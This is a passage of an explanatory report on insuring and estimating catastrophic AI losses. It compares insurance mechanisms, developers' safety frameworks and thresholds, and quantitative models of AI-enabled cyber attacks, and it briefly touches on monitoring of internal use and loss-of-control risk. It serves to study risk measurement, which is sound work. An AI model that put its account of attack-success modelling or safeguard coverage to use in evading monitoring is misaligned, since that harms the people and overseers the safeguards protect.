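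Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a certified attack large enough to trigger the programme, each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the claims above that. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor the insurers that have paid their share owe any more. The government charges nothing in advance, although it can recover some of its costs from policyholders later. Trout and colleagues call the programme a subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

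### AI exclusions and new cover in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have not priced or measured this risk.

Insurers have begun to remove AI coverage from their policies. In January 2026, new standard wording took effect in the United States that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Exclusions protect insurers from a risk they have not priced, but leave policyholders to bear the losses.

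Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. They found that insurers are specialising. Munich Re emphasises models whose performance declines over time, Armilla emphasises false outputs and wider AI liability, and Coalition emphasises deepfakes. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, including marketing, so it cannot show which claims they would pay. Leung and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the cover available.

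Leung and colleagues test insurability with six criteria, including a bounded maximum loss and losses that are independent of one another. A policy limit satisfies the first, but independence is harder to achieve when three companies supply most of the models. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

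A small example shows the effect on capital. An insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and VaR at 99.5% is $190 million. Now suppose that part of each customer's 1% comes from a fault in a shared model, which would trigger every policy at once. The expected payment hardly changes, but the capital requirement does:

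| Yearly chance of a shared fault | VaR at 99.5% (EU rule) | ES at 99% (Swiss rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $150 million | $4.1 billion |
| 0.6% | $10 billion | $6.0 billion |

If the chance of a shared fault is 0.4%, the EU rule would require less capital than if there were no shared fault. Nobody can currently tell whether that chance is 0.4% or 0.6%, so the Swiss rule is more sensible here. The limits make ES finite.

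Real customers would not all be affected equally. Trout and colleagues note that AI providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup provider. This helps with an outage, but less with harm that has already happened or with an attack that works on every model. Losses can also share a legal cause, such as a court ruling that makes many AI companies liable at once.

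According to Trout and colleagues, the most workable policy for now excludes losses that originate in the provider's model. The remaining losses are closer to independent, so an insurer can pool them. But without detailed technical logs, a customer may be unable to tell whether a bad output came from the model or from the customer's own settings. The exclusion therefore makes the price less uncertain but can leave the insurer and customer disputing whether a loss is covered.

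### Proposals for insuring AI catastrophes

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that amount. They propose several ways to extend this cover.

The first is *catastrophe modelling* for AI. Each scenario would define the event, trace how losses spread between companies, and estimate the largest probable loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Insurers would also need to know what share of AI agents depends on each model provider, cloud company and software tool, which nobody tracks systematically. The modelling is worth doing even if the probability estimates are poor, because an insurer that knows which providers its customers use can calculate what one provider's failure would cost it.

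A *developers' mutual* would be an insurer that the leading AI companies own and use to cover one another. Each would have a reason to inspect the others, since it would pay for their accidents, and the mutual could fund safety research that no company would pay for alone. The main difficulty is that it would have few members. The United States has more than 90 nuclear reactors, so the industry's $13 billion tier costs less than $150 million per reactor. Three AI developers splitting the same amount would owe over $4 billion each. They might afford that in a normal year, but a disaster large enough to require it could also damage public trust in all three. A mutual is therefore more promising as a way to prevent losses than as a source of money for the largest ones.

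*Catastrophe bonds* raise money from investors instead. Investors put, say, $500 million into a trust and receive interest above the market rate. If a specified catastrophe occurs, the trust uses some or all of the money to pay claims, and otherwise the investors get it back. Their loss cannot exceed what they put in, and the money is already in the trust when the catastrophe happens. With a 1% chance of losing everything in a year, the expected loss is $5 million, and investors would want considerably more than that for a risk they do not understand. Trout and colleagues say such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some proponents hope to infer the probability of an AI catastrophe from bond prices, but investors know much less about the models than the developers do.

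The remaining proposals require government action. Lawmakers could make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence, and make the industry share any damages that one developer cannot pay. The government could also promise in advance to cover losses above a certain amount, and in return require premiums, disclosure and security measures. Trout and colleagues prefer such a promise to an improvised rescue, because companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

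### How much of an AI catastrophe is insurable

The case for partial insurance is that an insurer can cover just one layer of a loss, which has a finite price even if α is below 1. Nuclear insurers had little data on a new technology, but they priced it by inspecting it closely. AI is easier to test than a reactor because an insurer can attack a copy of the system thousands of times without risk to anyone. Trout and colleagues believe that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards, though today's limits are $50 million. Their lead author works for a company in that market.

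The case against insuring catastrophic AI losses is that insurance relies on pooling, which fails if losses strike together or their distribution has an infinite mean. AI also changes too quickly for claims data to stay relevant, and no premium deters a criminal who misuses a model that somebody else bought. Insurers' capital is also limited. The 131 insurers in the FINMA survey together held 192.5 billion Swiss francs of capital at the start of 2024, and they need it for every other risk they cover.

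The two cases mostly concern different parts of the loss, so they conflict less than they seem to. Insurance with firm limits is realistic for separate failures at individual companies, and for some shared failures if insurers track how many customers depend on each provider, but not for most of a loss in the hundreds of billions. If the United States copied the nuclear tiers for AI and an accident caused $200 billion of harm, insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the industry $13 billion. The other $186.5 billion, or 93%, would fall on taxpayers if the government chose to pay, and otherwise on the victims.

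## How frontier AI developers and risk modellers estimate losses

Insurers estimate their worst losses to decide how much capital to hold, whereas AI developers need to decide whether a model is safe enough to use internally or release. Developers rely mainly on tests of what the model can do, but independent researchers have begun to estimate the dollar losses it could cause.

### What developers count as a catastrophe

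California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Act counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

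The single-incident condition excludes a lot of harm. Thirty-six romance scams as large as the one in Taipei would together cost more than $1 billion, but would reach the threshold only if they counted as one incident.

The EU code names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets no threshold in euros or deaths. Companies have to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may give a rating in words, such as "moderate". OpenAI says it estimates both for every risk except manipulation, where its approach is still at an early stage. Its framework does not include the estimates.

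OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold than the law does, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A $50 billion accident with no casualties would exceed the legal threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the newer framework.

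Anthropic gives no figure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It leaves the California thresholds to separate documents. The clearest indication of scale is its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which covers those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, a disease that has killed about 7 million people by official counts.

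Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but does not quantify either. Several of its thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Actuaries calculate expected harm as probability times size, so a 1-in-100 chance of a $100 billion loss has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1 billion. The framework does not specify whether both would count as severe.

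### What a threshold leaves out

None of these frameworks contains a loss distribution, a tail measure such as VaR or ES, or a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, but the policy does not require numbers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the company's capability thresholds and separately assesses weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control.

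American aviation rules set a probability tolerance for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Such failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. With 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times, that would be one every 11 years. A tolerance for AI would likewise have to specify whether it applied to one model, one developer or the whole industry. If ten developers each accepted a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance for the industry would be about 1 in 100.

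A harm threshold has the same weakness as the open-ended top level of a severity scale: a $1.1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss fall in the same class. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident above California's $1 billion threshold is 1%, and losses above it follow a Pareto distribution. We can then calculate the chance of a loss above $200 billion, roughly where OpenAI's own definition begins:

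| Tail index α | Share of $1 billion incidents that exceed $200 billion | Yearly chance of a loss above $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 280,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 0.74 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |

A developer could therefore know the exact probability of crossing the legal threshold and still misestimate the probability of crossing its own threshold by a factor of more than 50.

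### Harm compared with what

Developers' capability thresholds also depend on a baseline, which differs by company. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new weapons. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. The same model could add less harm measured against Anthropic's baseline than against Google DeepMind's, because models from 2023 could already help an attacker a little.

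These fixed baselines at least prevent the standard from slipping as AI improves. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but it understates the total harm when every developer uses it. Suppose ten companies offer equivalent models, and criminals use them to cause $10 billion of harm a year. Each company can correctly report that withdrawing its own model would prevent almost none of the harm, because the criminals would switch to another. The ten reported contributions would then add up to nearly zero.

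Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution to them is small. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Absolute loss is the better starting point for tail estimation because an analyst can subtract a baseline later. A dataset should record the full loss to everyone for the same reason.

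Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches one of the company's critical thresholds. Some researchers have tried to attach probabilities to such arguments. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every step. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, the conclusion is about 90% certain. Raising it to 99% requires 99.9% certainty in each claim, which few tests of an AI system could justify.

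### A threshold in use

OpenAI's response to its Astra model in 2026 shows how a threshold works in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Its policy allows it to treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot exclude the possibility. By 1 September, further tests had confirmed that Astra had reached the level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards.

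Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. The threshold led to action within weeks, before anyone could have collected data on losses. But we cannot use the threshold to judge whether a 20% overhead is too much or far too little, because that depends on how much harm the monitoring prevents. Working that out requires estimating losses with and without the monitoring.

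OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection: isolated environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. Each layer should reduce losses, but unless developers measure by how much, the size of the remaining risk is unknown.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

The most detailed public attempt to connect AI capabilities to dollar losses comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for a different kind of attack, such as ransomware or the disruption of infrastructure. All of them use the same basic formula:

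expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases these inputs to 75 groups, 40 attempts per group, a 6% success rate and $600,000 per success, the expected damage rises to $108 million a year, which is 5.4 times as much, even though no input more than doubles.

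The researchers model the chance of success separately because an attack takes several steps. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and linked them in a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each step depends on others. In the simplest case, the probabilities multiply, so five steps with an 80% chance each give a 33% chance of success. Raising each to 90% gives 59%.

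The researchers estimated the effect of AI using two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, ordered by difficulty. They asked experts what each input would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI could reliably solve. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Murray and colleagues aim for about five levels of difficulty per input, so that an analyst can read off the estimated risk from a new model's test score.

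Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one attack model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other attack models, the researchers used language models instructed to act as experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a value for each input from the fitted distributions and calculate the damage.

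In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The researchers do not yet recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

### How far to trust the experts

Human experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage from a successful attack, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while damage has no such limit. The experts also disagreed more when the AI could solve harder tasks. The estimates are therefore least certain for large losses and very capable models, which are the most important cases for analysing catastrophes.

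Murray and colleagues found that, when estimating quantities, the simulated experts often predicted a much smaller effect of AI than the humans did. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI, and their estimates of total risk fell further below the humans' as the tasks became harder. The researchers call the simulated estimates "conservative", meaning low, but a cautious estimate of tail risk would err on the high side. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but the results of the models that rely on simulated experts are probably more uncertain than they appear.

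The researchers also tested whether a human reviewer would notice mistakes. They changed three of twelve probabilities in one attack model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and estimates of attacks without AI, for which historical evidence exists. It does not show that experts can predict how a much more capable AI would change those estimates.

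The estimate also depends on how an analyst combines the experts' answers. The method simulates the damage separately for each expert and pools the results. If eight of nine experts expect about $100 million of damage a year and one expects $10 billion, the median of the pooled results is near $100 million but the mean is $1.2 billion. Removing the ninth expert would lower the mean to about $100 million, much as removing the largest incident can change an estimate based on incident data.

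The four inputs may also be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each is equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower than its central estimate. If the errors are independent, they cancel out on average. If all four inputs are high or low together, the average damage is 2.6 times as large as in the independent case. The inputs could easily be linked in this way, since an AI that makes attacks easier could attract more attackers and help each one succeed.

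Finally, the test scores have a ceiling. The highest level in the risk models is an AI that can reliably perform every task in the two benchmarks, so a more capable AI would get the same score and the same estimated damage. Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks on which the best AI models still score well below the maximum, but that can change quickly as AI improves.

### Expected damage and a bad year

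These models output a distribution that describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss. It is easily mistaken for a distribution of the yearly losses themselves. Murray and colleagues explain that an expert's range reflects limited knowledge of an input, not how much the outcome varies naturally.

Two kinds of cyber risk illustrate the difference:

| Type of risk | Average yearly loss | VaR at 99.5% |
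|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 attacks a year, each costing $1 million | $1 billion | $1.08 billion |
| A 1% yearly chance of a single $100 billion attack | $1 billion | $100 billion |

An expert could be equally certain about the average in both cases. The simulation would then give the same narrow range around $1 billion for both, even though an insurer would need almost a hundred times as much capital for the second risk.

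Murray and colleagues want their method to support two kinds of claim. One is that, for a model with a certain test score, we can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. The other is that actual yearly damage has a certain probability of exceeding some amount. The experts' ranges can support the claim about expected damage, but the claim about actual damage also requires a distribution for the number and size of losses. Estimating the tail of that distribution involves all the problems of estimating α.

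### What a bounded range does to the average

After an expert gives a lowest, most likely and highest value, the analyst has to choose a curve that fits them. A common choice is the PERT distribution, a smooth curve that starts at a minimum a, peaks at the most likely value m and ends at a maximum b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

Bounds of this kind have practical advantages. Experts find it easier to give a range than to describe a tail, and the simulated average converges quickly because a few enormous draws cannot dominate it.

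A simulation that uses a PERT distribution can settle on a mean that mostly reflects the maximum. Suppose an expert thinks a successful attack will most likely cause $1 million in damage, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $100 million. The mean, in millions, is (0 + 4 × 1 + 100)/6, or $17.3 million, and the maximum contributes $16.7 million of that. The distribution also puts about 96% of the probability above $1 million, which is probably not what the expert meant. If the expert raises only the maximum, to $1 billion, the mean rises to $167 million.

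The same PERT curve gives damage above $90 million, which is close to the maximum, a probability of about 1 in 84,000. A Pareto distribution with α = 0.74 and a minimum of $1 million gives it a probability of 1 in 28. If that Pareto distribution is capped at $100 million, its mean is $9.9 million. Compared with the capped Pareto distribution, the PERT curve therefore overstates the average loss and greatly understates the chance of a loss near the cap.

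This comparison would be unfair if the expert were estimating the average damage from many attacks, because an average can have a thin tail even when single losses do not. But an analyst who used the curve for single losses would get a finite ES that depended largely on the expert's guess at a maximum. Treating the highest plausible value as impossible to exceed would also be wrong if the expert was only, say, 80% confident in the range.

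### Comparisons that survive a heavy tail

Estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk are more reliable than estimates of total losses in dollars. If AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by some factor, and the distribution of damage per attack stays the same, losses above any large amount become more frequent by the same factor. This holds for every value of the tail index α, even if the mean is infinite.

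In the earlier example, AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by 4.5, from 40 to 180 a year, and the damage from each by 1.2. The extra damage makes losses above a fixed large amount a further 1.2^α times as frequent, which is 1.14 when α is 0.74 and 1.31 when α is 1.5. Catastrophes therefore become 5.1 to 5.9 times as frequent. This range is narrow given how differently the two values of α affect ES.

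If a safeguard such as monitoring stops nine out of ten attacks regardless of their size, it also reduces the frequency of catastrophes by 90%. A developer can test whether it does this without knowing how much damage the worst attack would do.

These comparisons fail if AI changes the shape of the tail. Murray and colleagues distinguish AI that makes attacks more frequent or more likely to succeed from AI that lets attackers reach larger and better-defended victims. Reaching larger victims could make the tail heavier. For example, lowering α from 1.1 to 1 doubles the share of tail losses that are more than 1,000 times the smallest. Safeguards have a similar weakness if they stop ordinary criminals but not the few groups that can cause the largest losses.

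### Adding random events to the model

To account for events that have never happened, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to produce the missing distribution of yearly losses. One group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate how often each scenario would occur and how much it would cost.

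The model is a compound Poisson process, which insurers have long used. Catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and loss sizes follow a separate distribution. The expected yearly loss is λ times the average loss per event. The model represents both years with no catastrophe and years with several, which a model of expected damage alone does not.

The result still depends on the distribution chosen for the size of each loss. *Dark Speculation* includes an example with an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is e^(−x/μ), where μ is the average loss. Once a loss exceeds any given amount, the expected excess over that amount is μ. If the average is $10 billion, a loss that has reached $500 billion is expected to grow by only another $10 billion.

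Suppose an event occurs once in ten years on average and costs an average of $10 billion. These are the return periods for an exponential distribution and for a Pareto distribution with the same average and α = 1.5:

| Loss exceeds | Exponential | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 74 years | 147 years |
| $100 billion | 220,000 years | 1,600 years |
| $1 trillion | Effectively never | 52,000 years |

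Both distributions give an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but the exponential one makes moderately large losses more frequent and almost eliminates the largest. The exponential distribution is convenient for explaining the method but a poor choice for estimating catastrophic losses, because it builds in a light tail before underwriters have estimated how likely extreme losses are. A better approach would be to ask underwriters for the chance of exceeding several loss amounts in each scenario and fit the tail to their answers.

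Other researchers estimate the probability of a particular catastrophe. As Murray and colleagues describe, Halstead and Righetti start from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would raise the probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. This method shows which assumption matters, but it needs a separate estimate of how many people the epidemic would kill.

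### Triggers for action or estimates of loss

Insurers, banks, developers and independent modellers measure different things because they make different decisions:

| | Insurers | Banks | AI developers | Independent modellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of loss | The insurer's own yearly loss | The bank's own trading, default and operational losses | Deaths, property damage or a description in words | Society's expected yearly damage in dollars |
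| Data | Claims, inspections and simulated catastrophes | Market prices and past losses | Capability tests, expert attacks on the model and monitoring | Test scores, past attacks and expert judgement |
| Measure | VaR or ES | VaR, ES and a standard formula | Capability thresholds | A range for expected damage |
| Cap | Policy limits | Value of the asset; none for operational losses | None | Depends on the curve fitted to experts' ranges |
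| Who bears the excess | Policyholders, victims and the public | Creditors and the public | Victims and the public | Outside the model |
| Outside review | Regulators | Regulators | Mostly assessors the developer selects | Experts and readers of the published models |

Outside review of developers is increasing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic requires an external review, by reviewers with no financial interest in the company, when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. A bank's supervisor can go further and require the bank to hold more capital, even if the bank disagrees with the supervisor's assessment.

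Developers have good reasons to prefer thresholds to a capital figure. Capital pays for damage afterwards, but no amount of money would reverse a pandemic. Developers can also test a model before release, when no losses have occurred, and other people can repeat the test. An ES figure would be easier to manipulate than a test result. With losses capped at $10 trillion, a company that wanted to release a model could reduce the estimate in the earlier Pareto example from $24 billion to $65 million by choosing α = 1.5 instead of 0.74.

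This defence justifies using thresholds to decide when to act, but it does not explain where to set them or when safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its thresholds, but losses also depend on how many people use the model and what they use it for. When a model does reach a threshold, the company has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it acknowledges that these judgements are often partly subjective. As Murray and colleagues argue, a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it.

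Developers could supply much of the missing information without calculating ES. Each could publish the yearly probability that its models will contribute to a loss above $1 billion and above $200 billion, with and without its safeguards. If the two probabilities were 1% and 1 in 10,000, the implied α would be ln(100)/ln(200), or 0.87. If the smaller probability were off by a factor of three, α could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.08, so these figures would not be enough to determine whether the mean is finite.

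Developers' probability estimates would still be useful because events could prove them wrong. If five developers each estimated a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a separate $1 billion incident, and these estimates were right, the chance of two or more such incidents within five years would be only about 3%. Two incidents in that time would therefore give regulators strong evidence that the estimates were too low. Regulators could not test a threshold described in words this way, because it makes no prediction that they could check.
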